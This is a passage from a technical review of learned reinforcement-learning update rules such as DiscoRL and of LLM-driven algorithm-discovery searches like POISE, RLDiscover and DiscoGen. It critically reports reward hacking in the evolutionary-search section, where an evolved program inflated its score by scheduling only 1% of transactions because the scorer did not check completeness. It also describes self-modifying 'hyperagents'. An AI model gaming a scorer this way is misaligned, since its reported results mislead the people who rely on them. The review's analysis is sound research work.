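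Longer windows take more computation and memory, in proportion to the number of updates. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain how part of the DiscoRL team reduced both. A meta-gradient requires gradients of gradients. Standard programs calculate both by working backwards, so they must store the intermediate results of both passes. Because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, a program can do one of the two calculations forwards and avoid storing many of those results. In a representative test, this cut active memory by up to 95% and running time by up to 25%, and the gradients remained exact.

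Even so, 20 updates are a tiny part of an agent's lifetime. Most of the small test runs in Luo's study lasted at least 2,000 updates, and training on Atari takes far longer. The final scores suggest that short-horizon bias did no serious harm on these games, but we can't tell from them how good a rule a longer window would have produced.

### Scores on seen and unseen games

Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. That beat all the published rules in the comparison, including MuZero and the self-tuning actor-critic STACX, and training took less time than with MuZero. With 57 games, the interquartile mean leaves out roughly the 14 highest and the 14 lowest scores, so an agent could fail completely on the hardest games without lowering it. The interquartile mean also isn't comparable with the medians that earlier papers reported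 for MuZero and STACX.

The outer loop had used these same 57 games, so the rule may suit their rewards and pace in particular. It could not give new agents a strategy for Pong, because they started with random weights. The hand-designed rules had a similar advantage, since researchers had been developing algorithms on Atari for more than a decade.

The held-out results are therefore more informative. ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 has 30 three-dimensional levels. Crafter is a survival game where the player gathers materials and makes tools, NetHack is a long, complicated dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

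| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.86 (used in discovery) | Similar (used in discovery) |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods | Higher than Disco57 (used in discovery) |
| DMLab-30 | Held out | Higher than Disco57 (used in discovery) |
| Crafter | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack | Third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Higher than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | Held out | Close to MuZero |

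ProcGen provides the strongest evidence of transfer, because it covers many games and Disco57 had learned from none of them. Third place on NetHack is impressive because Oh and colleagues used no extra rewards or hand-written subtasks. But the challenge had ended in 2021, and its winner, AutoAscend, was a bot with a hand-written strategy. Disco57 also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used in discovery. Learned optimizers such as VeLO had struggled with such increases in scale.

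Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every benchmark except Atari, where the two were about equal. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are not evidence of transfer, because it was meta-trained on both. It also did better on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, the only benchmarks new to both rules. But discovering Disco103 took almost twice as much computation, so the wider range of training environments may not explain all of the improvement.

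### Which parts mattered

Oh and colleagues also ran the discovery process with parts missing. Removing either the value function q or the free predictions y and z made the resulting rule worse. The same method also produced a much weaker rule when they replaced the Atari games with simple grid worlds, an extended version of those used for LPG.

Removing y and z hurt performance, which is good evidence that the outer loop found something useful that people had not specified. Further analysis supports this. Some of the free predictions rose sharply before large rewards, and some contained information about how random the policy would soon become. They also depended on different parts of the screen from those that affected the policy and the value function. When the researchers altered predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps also changed, so the rule had learned a form of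 bootstrapping. The predictions complement the value function, but what each one means is still unclear.

The drop in performance from removing q is harder to reconcile with the view that learning replaces design. LPG's outer loop had learned a substitute for a value function on toy tasks, but five years later, with far more computation, DiscoRL's outer loop still did better when people supplied an actual value function.

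Disco57 did better on ProcGen than rules learned from fewer Atari games, and performance rose as the number of games grew. LPG had shown a similar rise with up to 15 toy environments. The Disco57 result is the closest thing in the field to a scaling curve for learned update rules, and it is valuable because it is measured on held-out games. But it stops at 57 games and describes transfer from one set of video games to another. I wouldn't use it to predict the effect of learning a rule from 1,000 games, much less how a rule would perform on a different kind of task.

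The curve is still encouraging given Baxter's theory, which relates the number of tasks to the number of weights they share. According to Luo, the two recurrent parts of the meta-network have 256 and 128 units. Their connections from one step to the next alone have 4 × 256² + 4 × 128² = 327,680 weights, compared with 57 or 103 environments. Baxter's condition is only sufficient, so transfer can succeed without meeting it. It evidently did so here, presumably because the games have much in common and people had already built so much structure into the rule.

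### The cost of a discovery

Oh and colleagues used 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours to discover Disco57, and 2,048 cores for 60 hours to discover Disco103.

| Rule | Calculation | Core-hours | Core-hours per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 16 × 24 | 384 | 26 |
| Disco57 | 1,024 × 64 | 65,536 | 1,150 |
| Disco103 | 2,048 × 60 | 122,880 | 1,193 |

These are large amounts of compute for an academic group but modest for a big company. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so Disco103 took 61,440 chip-hours. VeLO took nearly 50 times as many, though not necessarily on the same type of chip. The rule has to be discovered only once, and then anyone can train agents with it.

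The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps in total. For each game, that equals about three agent lifetimes, or three ordinary experiments. Oh and colleagues argue that this compares well with manual research, which usually takes many more experiments as well as the researchers' time.

That comparison favors the outer loop, because it sets one successful discovery run against the whole process by which people arrive at a new algorithm. People first had to choose the form of the meta-network, the five outputs, the window of 20 updates and the settings of the outer loop. LPG and years of work on meta-gradients had already shown which of these ideas were promising, and any unsuccessful trial runs should count too. Each step also takes more compute than in an ordinary experiment, because of the meta-gradient. A fair comparison would include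 all of this for the discovered rule, and the failed ideas behind MuZero or PPO for the hand-designed ones. Nobody has published such figures, so the claim that machines now discover update rules with fewer resources than people remains unproven.

The next discovery may well take less work for anyone who reuses the same design, provided it suits the new tasks without another round of human changes. In that case the three lifetimes are the relevant number, because the earlier research doesn't have to be repeated.

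### The hand-designed parts that remain

The value function's target comes from Retrace, a method that people published in 2016. DiscoRL agents learn partly from stored experience, which may contain actions that the current policy would no longer choose. Retrace corrects for this by calculating

q̂(s, a) = r + γ[v(s′) + c(q̂(s′, a′) − q(s′, a′))]

where v(s′) is the average of q over the current policy's actions, and the weight c is at most 1. The weight shrinks if the policy has become less likely to choose the next action a′. Take a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, a next-state value of 10 and a later target that exceeds the agent's estimate by 4. With c = 1 the target is 13.6, with c = 0.5 it is 11.8, and with c = 0 the program ignores the later surprise and gets 10.

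Small details of this hand-designed part can greatly affect the results. In one of Luo's tests, an earlier version of the code took each weight c from one step too late, and Disco103 scored 0.39 below A2C in a large version of the simple game Catch. With the correct weights, the gap was 0.02, which is within the noise. The learned rule was the same in both versions, so anyone who saw only the first result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

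People also chose Adam as the optimizer, the KL divergence as the measure of distance to the targets, and the regularizers that keep the outer loop stable. The meta-network is one learned component in a carefully designed reinforcement learning system, though it can still be an advance. The proper comparison is with a hand-designed rule in the same system, with the same network and stored experience, and with 65,536 core-hours of tuning. That would show how much of the lead over MuZero and the others comes from the rule itself.

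The tests have weaknesses too. Most benchmarks used only two random seeds. The ProcGen average covers 16 games, so chance differences partly cancel out, but the result for a single environment comes from just two training runs. Oh and colleagues also tuned the learning rate on held-out tasks. Most users would tune PPO's learning rate too, and tuning doesn't change the rule's weights, but it means the held-out scores are not from a first attempt with fixed settings. Comparing against published scores adds some uncertainty, because other researchers tuned their methods with different amounts of effort.

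Finally, all the evidence concerns discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a detailed blog summary, points out that this leaves continuous control and robotics untested. The method itself requires discrete actions because the meta-network works with a separate set of outputs for each action. Controlling a robot arm that can apply any force within a range would require a different design.

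### Tests outside the original team

Google DeepMind released the code for *DiscoRL* (2025) and the weights of Disco103 under an open licence. The package is a minimal version whose only environment is the game Catch, and the company does not plan to maintain it actively. As of December 2026, there is no known independent replication of the Atari or ProcGen results, and no one outside the company has reported a discovery run of similar size.

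Luo ran the most thorough outside test. He rewrote the released rule in PyTorch, a more widely used programming library, and confirmed that his version gave nearly the same numbers as the original. He then trained small agents on simple tasks with Disco103 and with standard hand-designed algorithms. The table shows rewards or success rates from 0 to 1, except for Breakout, where it shows points per game.

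| Task | Disco103 | Hand-designed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Catch without episode breaks | 0.94 | 0.77 (DQN) |
| Tracking a moving target | 0.73 | 0.96 (DQN) |
| Small Breakout, after the controls switch | 8.8 | 5.3 (PPO) |
| DeepSea, 12 steps deep | 0.52 | 0.89 (A2C) |

In DeepSea, the agent gets the main reward only if it makes the right move at every step. Results varied so much between runs that the ranking isn't reliable. In a second DeepSea experiment, Disco103 solved the 12-step version in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. Overall, the rule was competitive on tasks much simpler than its meta-training games but had no general advantage over algorithms that are far easier to understand.

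One of these comparisons shows again how easily an unrelated setting can change which method does better. When Luo reversed the controls halfway through a run of Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much better, leading DQN by 0.52 in average score. But DQN was still learning from a store of 100,000 old steps, most of them from before the change. DQN led by 0.09 with a smaller store, and by 0.32 when Luo emptied the store at the moment of the change.

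Luo also tested the memory that the rule keeps between updates by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. With this memory, Disco103 learned Catch well for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The outer loop had apparently produced a rule that uses its memory to adjust to small rewards, which human designers usually handle with a normalization formula. In a small version of Breakout, though, the rule worked with all the multipliers even without the memory.

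His attempt at a full Atari game, Pong, failed. None of 30 training runs improved by even two points. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the runs were very short by Atari standards and the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the picture, which suggests a fault in the network or its training setup. But it does show that one can't yet simply plug the rule into a new visual agent.

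Two other follow-ups extend the method. *GREMLIN* (2026) examines whether people need to supply the games. It runs DiscoRL's discovery process on 16 environments that are neural networks with random weights, then tests the resulting rule on six games that people designed. Because of a limited budget, the experiment uses only small agents without image input, and it doesn't establish whether longer meta-training would produce a competitive rule. If longer training did, the outer loop would also take over supplying the games, which DiscoRL left to people.

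*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies Disco103 and other rules to tasks in which several agents learn together. This transfer is harder because the original rules came from agents that learned alone, while here each agent's partners change as they learn. The main comparisons between rules are exploratory, with eight matched sets of runs on each of two tasks, navigation and flocking in wind.

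A better update rule could matter most for language models, because companies now use large amounts of computation to train them with reinforcement learning. As of December 2026, there is no known published use of DiscoRL for this purpose. The closest is a forum post, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, whose author converted Disco103 to PyTorch to try it on language models but reported no results.

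Using DiscoRL to train a language model would require redesigning the part of the agent that produces the prediction z. Each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 600 numbers for each, z would contain 60 million numbers at every step. Another obstacle is that DiscoRL did worse without a value function, which GRPO leaves out to save computation.

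Discovering a new rule on language models would be harder still. A model with a billion parameters, together with Adam's running averages, takes up about 12 GB. Storing a copy for each of 20 updates would take 240 GB, not counting the network's intermediate results. A program can store less and recompute the rest, which takes more computation, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters. A rule for them would probably have to be discovered on much smaller models and then transferred to the large ones, as with learned optimizers.

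## Discovery benchmarks: algorithms written by language models

Unlike DiscoRL's network, an update rule written by a language model is short code that people can read. But if the rule beats the human code it started from, the improvement may come from the search, human ideas in the model's training text, or luck in selecting the rule.

### How the loop works

A person writes a scoring program and supplies at least one starting program. The loop then repeats four steps:

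1. A sampler draws earlier programs from an archive, favouring those with high scores.
2. The language model receives their code and scores, usually with a description of the task, and writes a new program.
3. The scoring program runs the new code. If the code is a learning algorithm, this means training a model or an agent with it.
4. The archive stores the new program if it is good enough or different enough from the others.

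The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the search accumulates knowledge only in the archive and the prompts.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, let a language model rewrite a single function inside a program that people had written. One problem was to find as many points as possible in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The function gave each point a priority, and fixed code added the points in that order. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. But Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success.

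DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, applied the loop to a loss function for training language models on human preferences. Each training example is a pair of answers, one of which people preferred. Let x measure how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. GPT-4 received several published losses with their scores and wrote new ones, and each new loss trained a model that another language model then judged. The best loss was

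L(x) = (1 − w) log(1 + e^(−x)) + w e^(−x), where w = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

Only the way of blending the two known parts was new. The blended loss L oddly rises around x = 0, from 0.79 at x = −0.1 to 0.85 at x = 0 and 0.87 at x = 0.1, before it starts to fall. Training starts at x = 0, so the loss at first pushes the model slightly away from the preferred answer. Few people would have designed a loss this way on purpose, but it still did well on tasks outside the search.

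AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on whole program files instead of one function. According to Peran and colleagues, a fast model, Gemini Flash, writes most of the candidates, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, handles the changes where quality matters most. Google has used some of the results in its own systems.

The archive matters because a search that always edits its best program soon produces many near-copies of it. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) groups programs by features such as length, number of loops and running time, and keeps only the best in each group. It sends about 90% of its requests to a small model for minor edits. At intervals, it shows a larger model good programs from very different groups and asks for one that fits none of those groups. LEVI got the best score on six of seven problems from computer systems research. It spent $4.50 on most problems, compared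 with $15 to $30 for earlier systems that relied on larger models. If that result holds up, the design of the search loop, which people still do, can matter as much as the strength of the model.

### Networks, formulas and code compared

Most papers compare a discovered rule only with hand-designed ones. Goldie and colleagues (2025) compared discovery methods with one another on the same learned parts: the penalty network of Learned Policy Optimization, the optimizer OPEN, a simpler optimizer without OPEN's extra inputs, and Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

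Black-box learning trained each part as a neural network, using evolution strategies or, for LPG, meta-gradients. Distillation then trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs on artificial inputs, without further learning from the environments. The second network's layers were either the same width or half as wide. Symbolic distillation fitted a formula to the same outputs. A language model, o3-mini, wrote each part as code, using the loop described above. Except for LPG, meta-training used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or a set of four simplified Atari games, and testing added other robots and games.

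| Learned part | Language model's starting point | Result of its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty | PPO | Worst on meta-training tasks, best on unseen ones |
| Simple optimizer | Gradient descent | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Gradient descent | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Adam | Better than the learned network on unseen tasks |
| LPG | None available | Not tried |

The language model's rules transferred well largely because they stayed close to existing algorithms. Its penalties closely resembled PPO's, and its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. That replacement appeared early in the search and used the extra inputs only to set a different learning rate for each layer. Later attempts to use more of these inputs did much worse. For OPEN without memory, many proposals didn't run, although the prompt gave the shape and range of every input.

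The language model's optimizers also had an advantage in testing because they used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment, including the test environments. The learned networks ran without such tuning. Someone who can't tune the learning rate on a new task should expect a smaller lead. The study also ran each discovery method only once for each part and set of training tasks, so a lucky search could have changed some rankings.

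Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved transfer slightly, probably because the copy smooths out details that fitted only the training tasks. It didn't work for OPEN with memory, which may run for tens of thousands of steps, whereas the copy was trained on sequences of 20 or 100 steps. Symbolic distillation already worked poorly with the simple optimizer's eight inputs, and for OPEN it produced formulas that were almost constant. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that formulas should transfer better than networks.

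Black-box learning needed by far the most training runs and produced results nobody could read, but it was the only method that made good use of many inputs over a long run. Language models did best on parts for which people already had a good, well-known rule. They had no starting point for LPG, the least conventional part in the study.

### Searching for a better GRPO

Peran and colleagues observe that successes so far come mostly from problems with fast and reliable scoring. Scoring in reinforcement learning is slow and unreliable, because each score requires a training run and varies with the random seed. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to reinforcement learning with their system, POISE. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 63 variants of GRPO, and each variant trained a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 problems. After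 each run, Gemini also wrote an explanation of the result, which was kept in the archive for later rounds.

Weak variants were worth keeping. The system expanded three parents at a time, and in 11 of 21 rounds the strongest descendant came from one of the two lower-scoring parents. The best variant overall came from a parent that scored 44.2, below GRPO's 47.8.

The table gives percentages. For the first three tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct.

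| Test | GRPO | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| AMC | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Minerva | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Weighted average | 47.8 | 52.5 |

Most of the gain comes from five problems on AIME 2025. The test has 30 problems, so the variant solved 13 instead of 8. At the test's weight of 0.2, those five problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained overall. The results hardly changed on the three tests that allowed a single attempt.

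POISE also used this weighted average to guide the search, so the winner's score is biased upward, as the best of many noisy scores is. If retraining with a new seed changed the average by a standard deviation of two points, the best of 63 variants no better than GRPO would appear about 4.7 points better, roughly the reported gain. The real variation may be smaller. Retraining the winner and GRPO several times and testing them on new problems would show whether the gain is real. Peng and colleagues' discovered version of GRPO lost its advantage on new problems.

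The explanation of the gain also needs care. Xia and colleagues attribute part of it to "analytic-variance scaling", which changes how the rule calculates the advantage of each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, where, for a group of G answers with rewards r,

σ² = (1/G) Σ(r − μ)² = (1/G) Σr² − μ²

GRPO uses the first expression and the discovered rule uses the second, but the two are equal. With one correct answer out of eight, both give σ = 0.33 and an advantage of 2.65 for the correct answer. They differ only in how they avoid dividing by zero. GRPO adds a small constant, and the new rule sets a minimum for σ. The variant's parent had normalized rewards across the whole batch, so the new rule mostly restored what GRPO already did. The variant also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a smaller bonus for randomness,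 and Xia and colleagues caution that its gain reflects all these changes together.

The winner's other change, validity masking, does alter the update by leaving badly formatted answers out of the group statistics. Suppose four answers in a group have the wrong format and get −1, while four have the right format but a wrong solution and get 0. Without masking, the mean is −0.5, so the wrong solutions have a positive advantage and the update reinforces them. Masking reduces their advantage to zero.

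In a separate test, Xia and colleagues told the system to favour rules that shorten the model's answers without reducing accuracy. Four of ten new variants produced shorter answers and a higher average score than GRPO. The best reduced the mean length from 474 to 336 words and scored 51.7. It rewarded brevity only in correct answers, and mainly on problems the model usually solved. Plain instructions can therefore steer such a search, but all the evidence comes from mathematics, and the researchers say they have not yet shown that the results transfer to other tasks.

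### What happens without the standard methods

A search that starts from GRPO or PPO is likely to produce algorithms that resemble them. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson therefore prohibited actor-critic methods, value functions that learn by bootstrapping, and several related techniques. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote complete update rules, and each rule was used to train five agents on each of five tasks. One generation of rules took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The choice of model made a large difference in these few runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those from Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.37 and 0.47.

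The two best rules learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them, CG-FPD, trains the policy to imitate these plans. The table compares CG-FPD with the best of four hand-designed rules, PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard method for controlling robots), on the five tasks the search hadn't used.

| Unseen task | Best hand-designed rule | CG-FPD |
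|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 |
| Swimmer | 95 (PPO) | 248 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 (several) | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 |
| Pusher | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 |

The large win on Swimmer suggests that the rule can do something useful that the standard ones don't, but on Walker2d it reached only about a third of SAC's score. A comparison with a hand-designed method that also learns a model of the environment would have been more informative. The scores are also the peaks of each training run, measured after Sygkounas and colleagues had tuned the new rules' settings. In many environments, the agents later lost some of what they had learned.

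Adding a bootstrapped value estimate to CG-FPD made its results more consistent but lowered its best scores on all three tasks tested. Prohibiting such estimates therefore didn't simply remove a part that the rule needed. Even so, Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that both discoveries are new combinations of existing mechanisms.

### Weak and strong starting points

*RLDiscover* provides the clearest evidence that gains depend on the starting code. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) divided standard reinforcement learning programs into five parts, such as the value function loss and the exploration rule. Their language model first changed one part at a time, chosen by a bandit algorithm, and later could change several together. Candidates first trained for 50,000 steps with one seed, promising ones for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five finalists for a million steps with three. Testing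 230 candidates this way took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training them all in full.

| Starting algorithm | Tasks | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, the researchers' own code | 17 | 39.8% |
| PPO, the researchers' own code | 5 | 83.6% |
| DQN, the researchers' own code | 4 | 32.1% |
| SAC, established open-source code | 9 | 2.6% |

The nine tasks in the last row also appear in the first, and on those nine the median gain was 20.1% when the search started from the researchers' own code. Starting from better code therefore removed most of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the score of the researchers' own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054, but raised the open-source version's score only from 11,002 to 11,065. On four of the nine tasks, the researchers' code was still worse after the search than the open-source code was before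 it.

The gains from strong code reached 20% or more on three tasks, including 27% on Ant. But each score is an average over three seeds, and Li and colleagues chose the winner by the same score they report, so the smallest gains could easily be noise. The largest reported gain, a factor of 363, is for a robot arm pushing an object. The baseline had learned almost nothing on that task, and the winner averaged 1,825 with a standard deviation of 1,875. On a similar task, picking up and placing an object, one seed scored 2,887 and the other two scored 3 and 4.

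Many of the evolved programs made the same changes. Sixteen of the 17 SAC winners, all five PPO winners and three of the four DQN winners replaced the squared error in the value function's training with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. People have used such losses for decades. Many SAC winners also changed how the agent combines its two value estimates. SAC normally takes the lower one to avoid overestimation, but these programs gradually shift between the lower one and the average during training. Li and colleagues say nobody had previously proposed such a schedule for SAC.

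They then tested four of the programs on eight new tasks each. Three improved results on six or seven of the eight tasks, and the fourth on only two. The fourth switched its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, whereas one that transferred well used the fraction of training completed. A reader of the code can see and replace the fixed numbers.

The search procedure also had a modest effect. Across eight combinations of task and algorithm, it scored 0.731, while five simplified versions scored between 0.687 and 0.704. On both PPO tasks, a version that fully trained just 13 candidates did better than the full procedure. Li and colleagues claim an advantage for their staged evaluation only with SAC, the algorithm for which they had chosen the evaluation's settings.

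### A test with hidden tasks

Each of these papers uses its own baseline and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a program that generates discovery tasks in 14 areas of machine learning. A task specifies which parts of the code an agent has to write, which datasets or environments it can experiment on, and which others will be used to test the result. The agent gets no information about the test datasets until it has finished.

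The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of datasets and code parts. Each of d datasets can go into meta-training, meta-testing or neither, which gives 3^d assignments, or 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 after excluding those with no training or no test datasets. With m parts of the code, there are 2^m − 1 ways to choose which ones the agent must write. Image classification has nine datasets and four parts, so there are 18,660 × 15 = 279,900 combinations, and six choices of objective and starting code raise the total to about 1.7 million. The total across all areas is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks come from reinforcement learning with several agents, so the number of really different problems is far smaller.

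DiscoBench is a fixed set of these tasks for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues tested three open models, each as an agent that could read files, write code and run experiments. They compared how well the resulting algorithms did on the same dataset and calculated Elo scores from the outcomes, as is done to rank chess players. The baseline was the standard human-written code.

| Author of the algorithm | Valid solutions | Elo, meta-training | Elo, meta-test |
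|---|---|---|---|
| People (baseline) | – | 1,129 | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1,031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

On the hidden datasets, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 146 points behind the human code, which means that the human code should win about 70% of comparisons between them. Failed attempts don't explain this gap, because comparisons with the human code carried no penalty for them. No agent beat the human code even when agents could retry until they had three valid solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 98 points behind on the datasets it could experiment on, which suggests that its algorithms partly fitted those datasets.

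When agents had to write every part of the algorithm instead of one, the share of valid solutions fell from 71% to 41% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 60% to 18% for GPT-OSS 120B. Many failures came from simple syntax errors or from code that assumed a particular input size and broke on another dataset.

The main tests started from nearly empty files, so an agent could have matched the baseline by writing the standard algorithm from memory. When DeepSeek-V3.2 started from working code on a set of quick tasks, its success rate rose from 75% to 92%, but the results often stayed close to that code. The 2025 comparison showed the same pattern.

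None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026. Goldie and colleagues chose open models for cost and reproducibility, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best closed models would perform. Better models are likely to overcome weaknesses such as simple coding errors first. Separating meta-training from hidden meta-test data will remain useful for testing those models.

DiscoGen can also help improve the agents. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The table compares the resulting agents on DiscoBench, and the last column covers only areas that were not used for tuning.

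| Tasks used for tuning | Elo, meta-training | Elo, meta-test | Elo, meta-test in new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Scores in both meta-test columns rise with the number of tasks, which fits Baxter's point that more data on the same tasks can't replace a wider range of tasks. The meta-training scores show no such trend, so an evaluation without hidden datasets would not have shown the effect. The improvement in new areas is small, and the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. Four points are too few to extrapolate far beyond 30 tasks.

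### How much does the loop add?

If a language model can already write good algorithms, asking it many times and keeping the best answer might work about as well as evolutionary search. Two papers from IBM Research tested this and examined how researchers compare search methods. Their tasks were three computer systems problems and two mathematical constructions, none of which involved reinforcement learning.

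For *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run. Papers often report a single run, but the ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. These are the expected best scores, multiplied by 1,000, for planning data transfers between cloud regions:

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
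| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

AdaEvolve would have been the better choice for a single run, and EvoX for 40 runs. On a database transaction scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with about 40 iterations per run, and further computation would have been better used to start new runs.

More runs also exposed a fault in the scoring program for this scheduling task. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any previous result, by scheduling one transaction out of every 100 and ignoring the rest. The scoring program did not check that the schedule was complete. LEVI scored 4,464 on the same kind of task, slightly above the 4,386 that EvoX reached with complete schedules, so LEVI's schedule should also be checked for completeness.

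The second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), compares evolution with independent sampling, where the model sees only the task description. Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample only 4,000 to 6,000, because evolution includes earlier programs in each prompt. If both methods get the same number of proposals, evolution therefore uses about six times as much of the language model's computation.

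With equal numbers of tokens, and after removing programs that exploited the scorers, evolution was at most 5% better in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. The other three were all on one geometry problem, where evolution was 23% to 28% better and the choice of method made little difference. Oved and colleagues suggest that on this problem improving a good program continues to help, whereas on the others a fresh attempt is nearly as good. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with another model showed the same pattern.

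The comparison may understate evolution's advantage at larger budgets. There were only enough samples to compare the two methods at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' full budget, and at that point evolution was still improving while sampling had nearly stopped.

Tokens are also the wrong unit for comparing most of the reinforcement learning searches. Fully evaluating one RLDiscover candidate takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours, so six times as many candidates would require roughly six times as much training. Comparing equal numbers of candidates would be fairer. Even then, evolution's average advantage in Oved and colleagues' tests was only 9%, compared with 7% at equal tokens. A convincing test of POISE or RLDiscover would therefore include a control in which the same model writes just as many variants of the starting algorithm without seeing any scores. It would then retrain the best algorithms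 from both the search and the control with new seeds.

### Searches that change how they search

In most of these systems, people decide in advance how the loop selects programs and prompts the language model for new ones. EvoX is a partial exception because it also evolves its selection rule. This gave it no consistent advantage in Oved and colleagues' comparison, which allowed each method the same number of tokens. On the geometry problem, EvoX beat sampling by 28%, while OpenEvolve, which has a fixed selection rule, beat it by 27%.

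*Hyperagents* (2026), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, builds on their Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits its own code and an archive keeps the useful versions. A hyperagent is a single editable program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so the system can change how it improves, much as Schmidhuber proposed in 1987.

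Zhang and colleagues tested the system on writing code, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for a simulated robot and grading solutions to mathematics problems. It improved over time and outperformed versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Without being instructed to, it developed a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards were better than the original hyperagent at producing new graders for mathematics, so some of what they had learned about improving agents carried over to a new area.

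People still supplied the tasks, the scoring and the language model, whose weights didn't change. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing which agents to develop further. None of the tests required a new learning algorithm. The robot task came closest, but the system rewrote only the reward function, and the robot learned with a reinforcement learning algorithm that people had designed.

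## Observation of practice: what current models and laboratories use

Most of the searches for new algorithms ran on small models. Companies that train large language models have far more computation and more to gain from a better pipeline, so their choices are a useful check on those results. Several publish technical reports on their training.

Many of these models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The largest model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token.

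### How developers chose each part

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) cover models of the same general kind. The Allen Institute for AI published *Olmo 3* (2025) along with its training data. NVIDIA has documented a family of models, from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describe how it compressed some of the larger ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the learning rate in unusual detail. The table groups the developers' main choices by method.

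| Part | Chosen by hand | Fitted to small runs | Found by search or learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | *DeepSeek-V4*, *Nemotron 3 Nano* | *Kimi K2* (number of experts) | *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* (layer sizes) |
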